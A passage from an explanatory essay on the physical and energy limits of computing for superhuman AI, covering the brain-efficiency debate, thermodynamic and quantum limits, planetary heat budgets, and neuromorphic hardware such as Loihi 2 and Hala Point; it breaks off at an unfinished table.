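
In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel gave prizes to Byrnes, spxtr, DaemonicSigil (for a long calculation of the energy needed to erase a bit) and Ege Erdil, one of the three researchers who estimated the limits of transistors. Gietelink Oldenziel had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas but was now "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model probably invalid. The prizes don't settle the physics, because they were awarded for advancing the debate and judged by a layman. Still, the objections to the tile model look decisive, and Cannell gives up much of the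 original claim by arguing instead for a practical trade-off.

The practical version of his claim can be checked against the transistor estimate:

| Computer | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Brain, if it does 10^13 FLOP/s | 5×10^11 |
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4×10^12 |
| Brain, if it does 10^15 FLOP/s | 5×10^13 |
| Limit for ordinary chips, 16-bit | 2.9×10^14 |
| Limit for ordinary chips, 4-bit | 4.7×10^15 |
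| Brain, if it does 10^17 FLOP/s | 5×10^15 |

If the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, it is about as energy-efficient as ordinary chips can ever get, and Cannell is roughly right about practical computers even though his physics is wrong. If it does 10^15, chips could eventually become 6 to 90 times as efficient as the brain, depending on the precision that thinking requires. If it does 10^13, chips are already more efficient. The dispute therefore depends on the brain's FLOP/s, an uncertain number on which most other disputes about hardware also depend.

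### What it would mean for machines beyond the brain

Byrnes thinks that very little depends on the answer. A machine that used 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. He wrote in the prize thread that this is well below the minimum wage in Massachusetts, where he lives, then $14.25 an hour. At 10,000 times the brain's power, the electricity would cost $20 an hour, which is above that wage. Data centres also charge for cooling, backup power and security, which can quadruple the price of the electricity. But at the middle of Carlsmith's range, the electricity alone for one mind would cost about 15 cents an hour.

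Chips cost much more than the power they use. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 would use only about $3,000 of electricity in five years. Byrnes expects the world to run out of chips long before it runs out of electricity to run them. Cannell agreed that chips were the tighter constraint but pointed out that energy would matter eventually. He put the world's entire electricity supply at just under 5 terawatts, enough to run only 250 million machines at 20 kilowatts each. Energy matters more for robots, which have to carry their own supply.

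If the brain is near the limit of energy efficiency, machines could still far surpass it by using more power. A brain is limited by the food its owner eats and the size of the birth canal, while a data centre is not. At the brain's efficiency, the 1.1 gigawatts that the New Carlisle data centre uses would run the equivalent of 55 million brains. Increasing speed would be harder, because Cannell calculates that a brain-like machine running a million times faster would need about 10 megawatts, which would produce too much heat to remove from a space the size of a skull.

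The main effect would be on how quickly machines improve after the first one reaches human level. Cannell expects that machine to arrive when chips have little efficiency left to gain. Further progress would then require more power stations and factories, so he thinks a sudden leap to superintelligence is unlikely. If the brain is far from the limit, better hardware could keep adding to a machine's abilities for decades, or for a much shorter time if the machine speeds up the research. Critics in the thread replied that a sudden leap could come from better software alone, or from a machine with more hardware than a brain, and the energy limits don't rule out either.

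Efficiency would also affect who could own such a machine. One commenter on the awards hoped that if superhuman AI could never run on less than 10 kilowatts, governments could keep track of it. Another replied that one data centre rack uses about 10 kilowatts, and that an industrial-sized basement could hold a hundred such racks.

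## The limits that physics sets on any computer

A machine could surpass the brain by using more energy, more material or a better design, but physics limits how far each can go. A computer's energy limits how many steps it can take per second. Its energy and size together limit how much it can store, and the speed of light limits how quickly its parts can exchange signals. These limits are so far above what today's computers achieve that heat would limit a design much sooner.

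### Energy and speed

A computer takes a step by changing from one physical state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the first. In quantum mechanics, a changing state is a combination of parts with different energies, each of which oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The state becomes distinguishable from its starting point once the parts have drifted far enough out of step, which takes longer when the energies are low. In 1998 Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that it takes at least

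time = h ÷ (4 × E)

where h is Planck's constant, 6.6×10^-34 joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have. A system that keeps moving on to new states can go only half as fast, so each joule in a computer allows at most about 3×10^33 steps per second. The computer has to contain this energy but need not use it up, so the figure isn't comparable with the H100's 1.4×10^12 operations for each joule it turns into heat.

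The mathematician Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. He divided the whole energy of a computer's mass, E = mc², by Planck's constant and rounded up, which gave 2×10^47 bits per second per gram. He based this on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle for energy and time, and physicists have largely disputed that treatment, according to the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017). His number is still within a factor of three of what the 1998 theorem gives for the same mass.

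Neither number is a proven ceiling on computing speed, because a computer might not need a fully distinguishable state for every operation. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum system that is spread over many steps of its program at once. It passes through about three distinguishable states however long the program is, so its speed per joule has no upper limit. But the design uses an extra unit of memory for every step, so the machine must grow with the program. Jordan concluded that deriving a speed limit also requires assumptions about information density and signal speed.

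### How much information fits in a space

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on storage in 1981. A region with a fixed size and energy has only a finite number of states, because quantum uncertainty blurs any that are too alike. The number of bits it can hold is therefore at most

2π × energy × radius ÷ (ħ × c × ln 2)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. For matter at rest this comes to 2.6×10^43 bits for each kilogram and metre of radius. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, calculates that a hydrogen atom could hold at most 4 million bits and a proton 44. An object with the mass and size of a brain could hold about 2.5×10^42 bits, at least 10^26 times the highest synapse-based estimate of what the brain stores.

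Real materials would reach their storage limit long before that. Sandberg cites an estimate by the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler that a molecular memory would need about ten atoms per bit, or 5×10^21 bits per cubic centimetre. At that density, the exabyte of weights that would fill the memory of 12.5 million H100s would fit in a cube just over a millimetre wide.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

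In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd applied these limits to a computer with the mass and volume of a laptop, one kilogram and one litre. Its mass is equivalent to 9×10^16 joules, which allows up to 5.4×10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't change the total rate, because each one runs proportionally slower.

To estimate the memory, Lloyd treated all that energy as light trapped in the litre, at about 590 million kelvin, and counted the states it could be in. This gives 2×10^31 bits, which is 10^11 times less than Bekenstein's limit allows for the same kilogram.

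Nobody could build the computer in Lloyd's calculation by improving existing ones. Nearly all of a laptop's energy is in the mass of its atoms, and releasing it would be a thermonuclear explosion. The calculation assumes that the designer can control every particle in that explosion and keep the whole system perfectly isolated.

The computer would also make errors, and correcting them produces heat. Lloyd found that it could remove errors through its surface fast enough only if it made fewer than one per 10 billion operations. Even then it would have to take in and give off 4×10^26 watts, about the power output of the Sun.

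He also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It would hold up to 10^25 bits and could do about 10^40 operations per second, 10^25 times the middle estimate for the brain. These are operations on single bits, and a FLOP takes hundreds or thousands of them. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3×10^19 watts, more than 150 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. So this machine is possible only if it erases almost no bits.

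### Larger machines take longer to think

Doubling the radius of a solid computer gives it eight times the hardware, but signals take twice as long to cross it. Light needs about 42 milliseconds to cross the Earth's diameter. Sandberg notes that the human mind acts as a whole over a few tenths of a second. He calculates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be at most 30,000 kilometres wide, the distance light travels in a tenth of a second, before delays slowed it down.

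Under this limit, a mind as large as the Earth couldn't run much more than twice as fast as a person. At 1,000 times human speed the maximum width is 30 kilometres, and at a million times it is 30 metres, about the width of a building. Light travels a third more slowly in optical fibre, so machines that use it would have to be smaller.

Sandberg suggests that a larger mind could work in layers, with small, fast parts doing most of the processing and a slow top level coordinating them. The brain does something like this, since people react to many things before they are aware of them. A collective superintelligence could be any size if its tasks could tolerate the communication delays between its parts.

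Heat also limits size, because a solid ball produces it throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. The brain produces about 14,000 watts per cubic metre. By Sandberg's formula, a ball that produced heat at this density and lost it only by radiation would reach a surface temperature of 1,000 kelvin at a radius of about 12 metres. He expects molecular machinery to fail at roughly that temperature. Pipes and radiators would allow a bigger ball, but they take up space and increase the distance between processors.

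One of Sandberg's designs is a ball of diamond-like material 18,000 kilometres across. The processors form a layer only 1,350 metres deep, and wiring fills the rest. Each processor takes a step every trillionth of a second, so it would complete 60 billion steps while a signal crossed the ball. The whole machine would run at 4 kelvin and give off 10 gigawatts, about nine times what the New Carlisle data centre uses.

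A designer could instead make the machine smaller to speed up a single train of thought. The extreme case is a black hole, in which a bit takes about as long to change as a signal takes to travel around it. Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram black hole would still do 5.4×10^50 operations per second but would hold only 4×10^16 bits (about 5 petabytes) and would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds.

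Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, doubt that anyone could use a black hole as a computer. By their formula, a one-kilogram black hole could tolerate only about one error in 10^15 operations. Its answer would be scrambled in the radiation it emitted, and unscrambling it might itself take an enormous computation.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer loses information, as when it adds two numbers and keeps only the sum. A reversible computer keeps enough information to work backwards from every result to its inputs. Landauer considered this in the 1960s and gave up on it because the records would soon fill the memory.

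Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) explains a method for computing without erasing information, which Charles Bennett of IBM published in 1973. The computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to clear the records of its intermediate steps. This takes twice as long as an ordinary calculation. In 1989 Bennett showed that a little extra memory removes much of the delay.

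A reversible chip, which avoids erasing information, still gives off heat because its wires and transistors heat up whenever their voltage changes. Faster changes produce more heat, so the chip has to run slowly to save much energy. In the simplest circuits, the heat per operation is proportional to the speed, so ten chips running at a tenth of full speed would do the same work as one at full speed with a tenth of the power.

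This suits AI, which splits easily across many chips, but it would not help a speed superintelligence. At present prices it would also cost more than it saves. The electricity an H100 uses in five years costs about a tenth as much as the chip, so an operator would be buying nine more chips to save nine-tenths of a much smaller electricity bill.

Errors set a lower limit on the heat a computer produces. Reilly and Lloyd point out that a reversible computer needs blank memory to correct its errors, in proportion to its running time. If Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter made one error in 10^15 operations, correcting the errors at room temperature would produce about 1.5 megawatts of heat, as much power as 1,000 H100s and their cooling use.

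Engineers at MIT built prototype reversible chips in the 1990s, but these weren't good enough to save energy in practice, and interest faded. In 2022 Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, calculated exactly how the heat a reversible computer gives off depends on its speed. Earley later co-founded Vaire Computing, which is developing a commercial reversible chip with Michael Frank, who had joined the MIT group as a student. When Quanta Magazine reported on the work in May 2025, researchers were still looking forward to a practical reversible processor.

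### How much computing the Earth could host

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, distinguish solar and wind power, which redirect heat the planet would have received anyway, from fossil and nuclear power, which add new heat. They expect that if growth continues, the Earth's capacity to shed heat will become the main limit on AI within decades, but they don't say what that capacity is.

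A rough figure comes from deciding how much warming to accept. Suppose computers may add one watt of new heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. At standard estimates of how strongly the climate responds, this would eventually warm the planet by a little under 1 °C. The surface is 5.1×10^14 square metres, so the budget is about 5×10^14 watts, 25 times humanity's present energy use. The table assumes that all of it goes to computing and that one brain does 10^15 FLOP/s:

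| Efficiency of the computers | FLOP per joule | Total FLOP/s | Brain-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly today's, in use | 10^12 | 5×10^26 | 500 billion |
| Limit for ordinary transistors, 16-bit | 2.9×10^14 | 1.5×10^29 | 150 trillion |
| Landauer limit, ten bits erased per 8-bit operation | 3×10^19 | 1.5×10^34 | 1.5×10^19 |

The first efficiency figure comes from Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), and the last from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note. If a brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, every number in the last column falls by a factor of 100. At today's efficiency, the Earth could then host 5 billion brain-equivalents, fewer than the number of people alive.

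Solar power would raise the budget 20-fold if, as Sharma assumes, a civilisation that used its planet's sunlight had 10^16 watts available. Forethought's estimate is higher, at about 3,000 times present energy use, but that is half of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Panels on that scale would change the climate because they are darker than much of the ground they would cover.

Heat on this scale is decades away at the growth rates energy forecasters expect. Sharma reports that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 4.7×10^10 watts, and that the International Energy Agency projects 945 by 2030. If growth continued at that rate, data centres would reach 5×10^14 watts in nearly 70 years. If their power use doubled every year, they would reach it in about 13.

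### What the limits rule out

Bremermann used his limit to argue that no computer could solve certain problems by brute force. Chess has around 10^120 possible sequences of moves. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at his limit since the planet formed, would have processed about 2×10^92 bits, so it could have listed at most a tiny fraction of those sequences. The same limit would apply to a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues argue more broadly that an AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent and might still be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate.

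These limits hardly affect whether an ASI is possible. Doing the work of 300,000 experts takes about 3×10^20 FLOP/s at the middle estimate for the brain, and the figure in the first row of the table is more than a million times higher. Even if matching one brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the Earth could host, with current chips, over 15,000 machines that each do this work.

The limits do affect how long computing power can keep growing. The world's AI chips could do about 1.5×10^22 FLOP/s at the start of 2026, a trillionth of the figure in the table's last row. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold per year, they would reach that figure in about 23 years. To keep growing at that rate beyond the late 2040s, the industry would need reversible computers, far more solar power or data centres in space.

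## Neuromorphic computers

A neuromorphic computer copies some features of the brain that ordinary chips lack. It keeps memory and processing in the same place, and its parts work only when a signal reaches them. The engineer Carver Mead launched the field with a paper in 1990. Some researchers now argue that a machine with general intelligence would need hardware of this kind, because ordinary chips waste too much time and energy moving data.

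### How a neuromorphic chip works

A neuromorphic chip consists of many small cores, each with its own memory, whereas an ordinary AI chip fetches its weights from a large separate memory. Each neuromorphic core simulates a group of neurons and stores their voltages and the weights of their synapses. Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 120 cores.

When a simulated neuron fires, its core sends a message containing little more than an address to the cores that hold the receiving neurons. Each receiving core looks up the matching weights in its own memory and adds them to its neurons' voltages. The core doesn't need to multiply because every spike is the same size. A neuron that receives no spikes requires almost no computation.

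In the most common model of a spiking neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire, the voltage changes at each time step by this rule:

new voltage = leak × old voltage + sum of the weights of the synapses where a spike has just arrived

The leak is a number slightly below 1, so the effect of old spikes fades. If the new voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to zero. Suppose the leak is 0.9, the threshold is 1 and every arriving spike has a weight of 0.4. Three spikes in a row take the voltage to 0.4, 0.76 and 1.08, and the neuron fires. If the spikes arrive ten steps apart, the voltage never gets above about 0.61 and the neuron does not fire. The output therefore depends on the timing of the spikes as well as their number.

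An ordinary processor has a clock that ticks billions of times per second and synchronizes its parts. Neuromorphic designers mostly avoid a single shared clock, so idle parts use less energy. Loihi 2 compromises by letting its cores work at their own pace within a time step but making them wait for one another before starting the next, as Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*.

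Some designs do the arithmetic inside the memory. They store each weight as the electrical conductance of a device called a memristor, which a voltage pulse can change. The chip applies a voltage that represents the input, and by Ohm's law the current through the device equals the voltage times the conductance. If inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts are applied to memristors with conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens, the currents are 0.3 and 1.0 microamps. Both flow into the same wire, which carries their sum of 1.3 microamps. A grid of memristors, called a crossbar, multiplies a whole matrix by a list of inputs in one step without moving the weights.

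### When sparse activity saves energy

Hala Point, Intel's largest neuromorphic machine, can process 380 trillion synaptic events per second on at most 2,600 watts, according to Intel. That is about 7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per event. An H100 working at full speed with 8-bit numbers uses about 0.7 picojoules for one multiplication and one addition. A synaptic event on Hala Point therefore uses about ten times as much energy as the multiplication and addition it replaces, so the machine saves energy only if it can skip more than nine-tenths of those operations.

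An H100 uses 0.7 microjoules to compute every connection in a network with a million connections. If only 2% of the neurons fire, Hala Point processes 20,000 events and uses 0.14 microjoules, a fifth as much. But spiking networks often need many time steps to reach an answer. If this network needs 20 steps, with 2% of its neurons firing in each, Hala Point uses 2.8 microjoules, four times as much as the H100.

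Higher precision makes this worse. A neuron that encodes a number by how often it fires can represent only 16 values in 15 time steps, which is 4-bit precision, and it needs 255 steps for 8 bits.

With only one user, however, the H100 has to read each weight from memory for a single multiplication, which takes about 40 picojoules for an 8-bit weight. Hala Point would use less energy than the H100 even if every neuron fired, as long as the answer took no more than five steps. Neuromorphic chips therefore suit a single stream of live data, such as a camera's output, much better than a data centre that can serve many users at once.

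Intel reports that Hala Point reached 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, about five times the H100's peak efficiency. The test network had 90% of its connections removed, and only 10% of its neurons were active at a time, so the machine performed only 1% of the original operations. Each operation performed used about 7 picojoules, which averages 0.07 picojoules across all the original operations and is close to the reported figure. That figure therefore includes the 99% of operations that the machine skipped. The input was random noise, so the test doesn't show how much accuracy a useful network would lose with so many connections removed.

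### What has been built

Hala Point, delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024, packs 1,152 Loihi 2 chips into a box the size of a microwave oven and has about as many neurons as an owl's brain. Its cores can together read 16 petabytes per second from their own memories, the same rate as 4,800 H100s. Its chips can exchange only 5 terabytes per second with each other, about 3,000 times less, so a network has to keep most of its signals within a chip.

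Sandia also runs a machine built from SpiNNaker 2 chips made by the German company SpiNNcloud. According to The Next Platform's *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System*, it has 24 boards of 48 chips, and each chip has 152 small general-purpose cores. The machine can simulate about 175 million neurons, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Brain-based computing for ND solutions* compares to the brain of a small mammal. SpiNNcloud says the chips are 18 times as efficient as graphics chips. A reader of The Next Platform put each chip's power use at 2 to 5 watts, or 2.3 to 5.8 kilowatts for the whole machine.

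The largest of these machines by number of neurons is Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University unveiled in 2025. It has 960 chips and more than two billion neurons, close to the number in a macaque's brain. It also has over 100 billion synapses, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). The university says Darwin Monkey runs a brain-inspired version of a DeepSeek model that can reason and solve mathematical problems, but its announcement gives no test scores.

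| Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point, 2024 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | at most 2,600 watts |
| SpiNNaker 2 at Sandia, 2025 | 175 million | varies with the program | perhaps 2,300 to 5,800 watts |
| Darwin Monkey, 2025 | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 2,000 watts |

IBM's NorthPole, from 2023, is harder to classify because it keeps all 224 megabytes of its memory on the chip beside its 256 cores, but runs ordinary neural networks without spikes. IBM reported that it classified 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with similar transistors. Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues leave NorthPole out of the chart of neuron counts in their review *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (2025) because the chip's basic units aren't neurons. They expected machines with more than 10 billion neurons by 2026, five times as many as Darwin Monkey.

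Much of the 2026 news concerns plans and small prototypes. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new architecture that may be neuromorphic (Peddie, 2026, *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*). The start-up Unconventional AI raised $475 million in its first funding round (최, 2026, *80년 컴퓨팅의 규칙을 깨다…AI 컴퓨팅의 근본을 재설계하는 '언컨벤셔널 AI'*). The company aims to cut AI's energy use a thousandfold by using the physics of circuits to compute, much as a wind tunnel replaces a simulation of air flow.

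A small chip that computes inside its memory reconstructed the brain's surface from scans up to 478 times as fast as an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, according to TRT Haber's *Bilim insanları beyin hızında çalışan çip geliştirdi*. That is a very large gain, but it was for a single specialised task.

Neuromorphic computers can also use living neurons. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) describes a rack in Singapore that holds 16 million human neurons grown from stem cells. It needs 800 to 1,000 watts, mostly to run the electronics and keep the cells alive, so it supports about one twenty-fifth as many neurons per watt as Hala Point. Its makers have published no benchmarks.

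### From Hala Point to a whole brain

The brain has about 10^14 synapses. Matching that number would take roughly 780 Hala Points, which would have 900,000 chips and draw about 2 megawatts at full power. The brain uses 20 watts, or 100,000 times less.

Running at the brain's speed, the machine might draw much less than 2 megawatts. The brain's synapses receive 10^13 to 10^14 spikes per second if neurons fire between once every ten seconds and once a second. At 7 picojoules per spike received, processing them would take 70 to 700 watts. The machine would need 900,000 chips mainly to store the synapses, and those chips could process thousands of times more spikes than the brain does. Their power use would depend on how much they drew while idle.

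The spare capacity could be used to run the simulation faster. Intel says Hala Point can simulate all its neurons 20 times as fast as a brain runs. If the larger machine could do the same, it would do as much thinking as 20 brains, using about 100 kilowatts per brain. A data centre full of H100s needs 1.5 kilowatts per brain if the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, and 150 kilowatts if it does 10^17. Hala Point's technology would therefore use less power than H100s only if the brain's computation is near the top of Carlsmith's range.

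Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and their partners aim to design a machine that has as many neurons as the human cortex and fits in a two-square-metre box (Dickman, 2025, *Neuromorphic computing*). They calculate that it could use 10 kilowatts and run 250,000 to 1,000,000 times as fast as a brain. That is a two-hundredth of the power of the scaled-up Hala Point and more than 10,000 times its speed.

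If the cortex handles at least 10^13 synaptic events per second, a machine 250,000 times as fast would have to handle at least 2.5×10^18. On 10 kilowatts, each event could use at most 0.004 picojoules, about 1,700 times less than on Hala Point. The project's concept drawing shows wafers the size of a vinyl record with a billion synapses each, so 10^14 synapses would fill 100,000 wafers. Nobody has built one of these machines yet, but Jeff Shainline, one of the collaborators, expects them to grow quickly once a commercial factory can make the complete networks.

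### The argument that ASI needs brain-like hardware

The argument for necessity has three premises:

1. A machine as intelligent as a person, or more so, has to work like the brain, with a vast number of sparsely connected neurons.
2. Ordinary chips can't do this at any reasonable cost.
3. Neuromorphic hardware can.

Mishra's preprint *The Dimensionality Gap* (2026) mainly defends the claim about ordinary chips and describes three barriers to emulating a brain on them.

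The first barrier comes from the flatness of chips. The amount of data that can cross between two halves of a machine limits how well they work together. In a flat chip, the boundary between the halves is a line, whose length grows as N^(1/2), where N is the number of neurons. In a solid brain, it is a surface, whose area grows as N^(2/3). The brain's advantage is therefore N^(1/6), or about 66 for 86 billion neurons. Mishra gives 660 because of an arithmetic error, and multiplies that figure by the 7,000 synapses of a typical neuron to get 4.6 million extra data movements.

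Even with the right number, this overstates the problem. Wires are far faster than nerve fibres. Naming one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so one link carrying a billion bits per second can transmit the spikes of 27 million neurons that each fire once a second. Multiplying by 7,000 also assumes a separate message for every synapse, but a chip can send one message across the cut and let the cores on the far side look up the synapses.

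The second barrier is memory bandwidth. Mishra allows 8 bytes for every spike that reaches a synapse, or 4.8×10^15 bytes per second for the whole brain. About 1,400 H100s have that much bandwidth. If neurons fire only once every ten seconds, 140 would be enough. But each neuron's synapses are scattered through memory, and graphics chips reach only 1% to 10% of their peak speed on scattered data, so the real requirement could be 10 to 100 times higher.

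The third barrier is energy, where the preprint contains a larger error. Its figure of 60 picojoules per operation for the H100 assumes that the chip does 10^13 operations per second, when it does about 10^15. The arithmetic for 10^14 synaptic events per second would take around 70 watts, not 6 kilowatts. Most of the energy would go into memory. At Mishra's figure of 640 picojoules for each access to ordinary memory, the total is about 64 kilowatts. The preprint's range is 60 kilowatts to 6 megawatts.

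Mishra calls these barriers minimum costs and accepts that a cluster of 10,000 to a million graphics chips could overcome them by brute force. The preprint dismisses such a cluster as impractical, but New Carlisle already has the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, so the hardware to emulate one brain is within reach. Emulating 300,000 brains would take 42 million H100s even at the lowest bandwidth figure, almost three times the world's stock at the start of 2026. If ASI required emulating every synapse of hundreds of thousands of minds, ordinary chips would be a very bad way to build it.

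The argument then depends on whether intelligence has to work like the brain. The preprint explicitly does not claim this, and accepts that language models may never need brain-like hardware. Kudithipudi and colleagues list advantages of neuromorphic systems, including nearby memory, sparse signals and learning that each synapse can do locally. They write that engineers could achieve the same optimisations without copying biology, though they expect copying evolution's solutions to be quicker. They also question whether neurons and synapses are the right level of detail to copy.

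A simpler objection to the claim that superintelligence strictly requires neuromorphic hardware is that an ordinary computer can simulate any digital neuromorphic chip, given enough time and memory. Abreu and colleagues ran such a simulation to check their work, and the Loihi 2 chip's results closely matched it. The hardware affects how fast a program runs and how much it costs to run, but it can't make a digital program more intelligent.

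The best argument for neuromorphic hardware is that it might help researchers discover better algorithms. Kudithipudi and colleagues mention the "hardware lottery", in which some methods succeed because they suit the available machines. Graphics chips suit dense grids of numbers, so researchers may never have tested brain-like algorithms properly. If one of those algorithms were much better, researchers might need neuromorphic hardware to discover it, even though ordinary chips could run it afterwards, less efficiently. But Kudithipudi and colleagues also think a breakthrough might come from a small machine, just as AlexNet was trained on two graphics chips, and small neuromorphic machines have been available for years.

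### A language model on Loihi 2

Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million weights to run on Loihi 2. The model avoids multiplying matrices. Its main weights take only three values (a positive number, its negative, and zero), and it keeps a fixed-size summary, updated with each token, instead of a growing key-value cache. The comparison below uses 16,000-token texts and one user at a time. The Jetson is a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices.

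| Model and hardware | Writing, tokens per second | Writing, joules per token | Reading, tokens per second | Reading, joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370M model on Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 0.4 | 6,632 | 0.0037 |
| Same model on an H100 | 13.5 | 9.8 | 84,600 | 0.0009 |
| Transformer of the same size on an H100 | 20.9 | 8.2 | 60,500 | 0.0038 |
| 500M Transformer on a Jetson | 12.6 | 1.2 | 3,617 | 0.0053 |

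The Loihi 2 figures are estimates from a preliminary version. They show a large advantage for Loihi 2 in generating text, where each token has to wait for the one before. But when the same model reads a long text, the H100 is 13 times as fast and uses a quarter of the energy.

The text-generation result overstates Loihi 2's advantage over the H100. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 0.74 gigabytes, which an H100 can read about 4,500 times per second, yet the H100 generated only 13.5 tokens per second. The software was using well under 1% of the chip's memory bandwidth, and a commercial operator would also serve many users at once. The comparison with the Jetson is fairer. Loihi 2 was about three times as fast as the Jetson and used a third of the energy.

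On six language tests, the model averaged 39.6%, against 41.1% for an ordinary Transformer of the same size. A slightly larger Qwen model scored 51.1%, but the researchers attributed much of that lead to better training. Cutting the weights to 8 bits, as Loihi 2 requires, did not lower accuracy. Cutting the signals between neurons to 8 bits as well lowered the average to 35.4% in the version adjusted for the chip's arithmetic, so the researchers kept 16-bit signals. The neurons therefore exchange numbers, and the model relies little on all-or-nothing spikes.

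Sparsity didn't help with storage either. About 35% of the model's weights are zero, and Loihi 2 saves energy by skipping them. But a list of the nonzero weights also has to record where each one belongs. For these three-valued weights, such a list would take about 7.5 times as much memory as storing the full grid.

### Training and software

Training a spiking network is difficult because a spike is all or nothing. Ordinary training calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the error. In a spiking network, a tiny change usually doesn't affect whether a neuron fires, so the calculation gives zero and the network learns nothing.

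Developers have two main ways to train spiking networks. One is to train an ordinary network and then convert it, so that each neuron's firing rate stands for its original output. The converted network needs many time steps to be precise, which uses up the energy savings. The other is to train the spiking network directly, replacing the sharp threshold with a smooth slope when calculating the error. This works with fewer steps, but the computer has to store every neuron's state at every step, so training a network that runs for 100 steps takes about 100 times as much working memory as training one that runs for a single step. Using fewer steps makes the signals coarser, which is one reason spiking networks have tended to be less accurate than ordinary ones of the same size.

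Learning rules that use only the signals at each synapse would avoid most of this work. They would also let a machine keep learning while in use, which today's models can't do. That ability is probably the most interesting thing neuromorphic hardware could offer an ASI. Intel hopes that future neuromorphic language models will learn continuously, and Zhejiang University says its chips support learning in real time. But Kudithipudi and colleagues still list lifelong learning as an open question, and graphics chips can run local learning rules too.

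Software is another obstacle. A developer can write a network in PyTorch, a popular programming framework, and run it on many kinds of ordinary hardware without knowing how the chips work. Neuromorphic chips differ so much that a program for one often won't run on another, and Kudithipudi and colleagues note that developers often have to work at a very low level. No tools exist for running large models across many machines. The Belgian research centre imec had a similar problem. Its early spiking chips were very efficient but had few uses, so its newer ones combine spiking parts with more general AI circuits, according to IO+'s *The future of computing will not be solved by a faster chip* (2026).

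### Analog chips and their flaws

Storing weights as conductances should save the most energy, but no two memory devices are alike. Designers can compensate for this variation by continuing to train the network on the chip. The devices' conductance also drifts, current leaks through them, and each rewrite wears them out a little. Kudithipudi and colleagues say that a suitable device should survive more than 10^17 rewrites and use about 0.001 picojoules per bit.

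These arrays are also small. Wright and colleagues report that the largest programmable crossbars store about a million weights each, and that no chip made of them stores as many as 100 million. A model with a trillion weights would need more than 10,000 such chips, and a network with as many weights as the brain has synapses would need more than a million.

Training on the chip adjusts the weights to the defects of one particular device, so they may not work on another. This drawback matters more for superintelligence, because analog machines couldn't easily share weights or pool what they learn, as the digital copies in a collective superintelligence could. Each machine would have to learn separately. The living neurons in Singapore are an extreme case, since they last about six months and whatever they have learned is lost when they die.

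### Ordinary chips are becoming more brain-like

Outside neuromorphic computing, the AI industry already uses sparse activity in mixture-of-experts models and nearby memory in chips with on-chip memory, such as the Groq 3.

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2026 that the way to save energy was to avoid moving data, and the company is exploring ways to stack memory directly on the processor, according to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*.

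Hector Gonzalez, who runs SpiNNcloud, argues that his chips gain an advantage as models use smaller and smaller parts of themselves at a time, because hardware then has to switch on many tiny pieces independently. The Next Platform quotes him as saying that graphics chips work better with fully used blocks. He may be right about very sparse models, but developers design models for the chips they have, so the sparse models that succeed are likely to be ones that graphics chips can run reasonably well.

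### Networks fixed in hardware

A more radical way to bring memory and processing together is to build the weights into the chip permanently. Wright and colleagues point out that a rewritable memory cell for this kind of computing is over ten times as large as a read-only one. It also needs extra circuits for writing. A read-only chip can therefore hold more weights, and its data travels shorter distances.

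The start-up Taalas has made a chip, the HC1, with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model hard-wired into it. It produces about 10,000 tokens per second for one user, roughly ten times as fast as a graphics chip running the same model and on a tenth of the power. A separate proposal, which is only a design, would encode weights in the routing of a chip's metal wires, with a predicted thousandfold gain in efficiency. Both still need rewritable memory for the key-value cache.

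The proposal in *Physical Foundation Models* is to have the physics of a material perform almost the whole computation. In the main example, a pulse of light travels through a long glass tube whose internal structure encodes the weights, at about one cubic micrometre each. These are Wright and colleagues' rough estimates for a single pass through the model:

| Weights | Glass tube | Energy, glass | Energy, graphics chips |
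|---|---|---|---|
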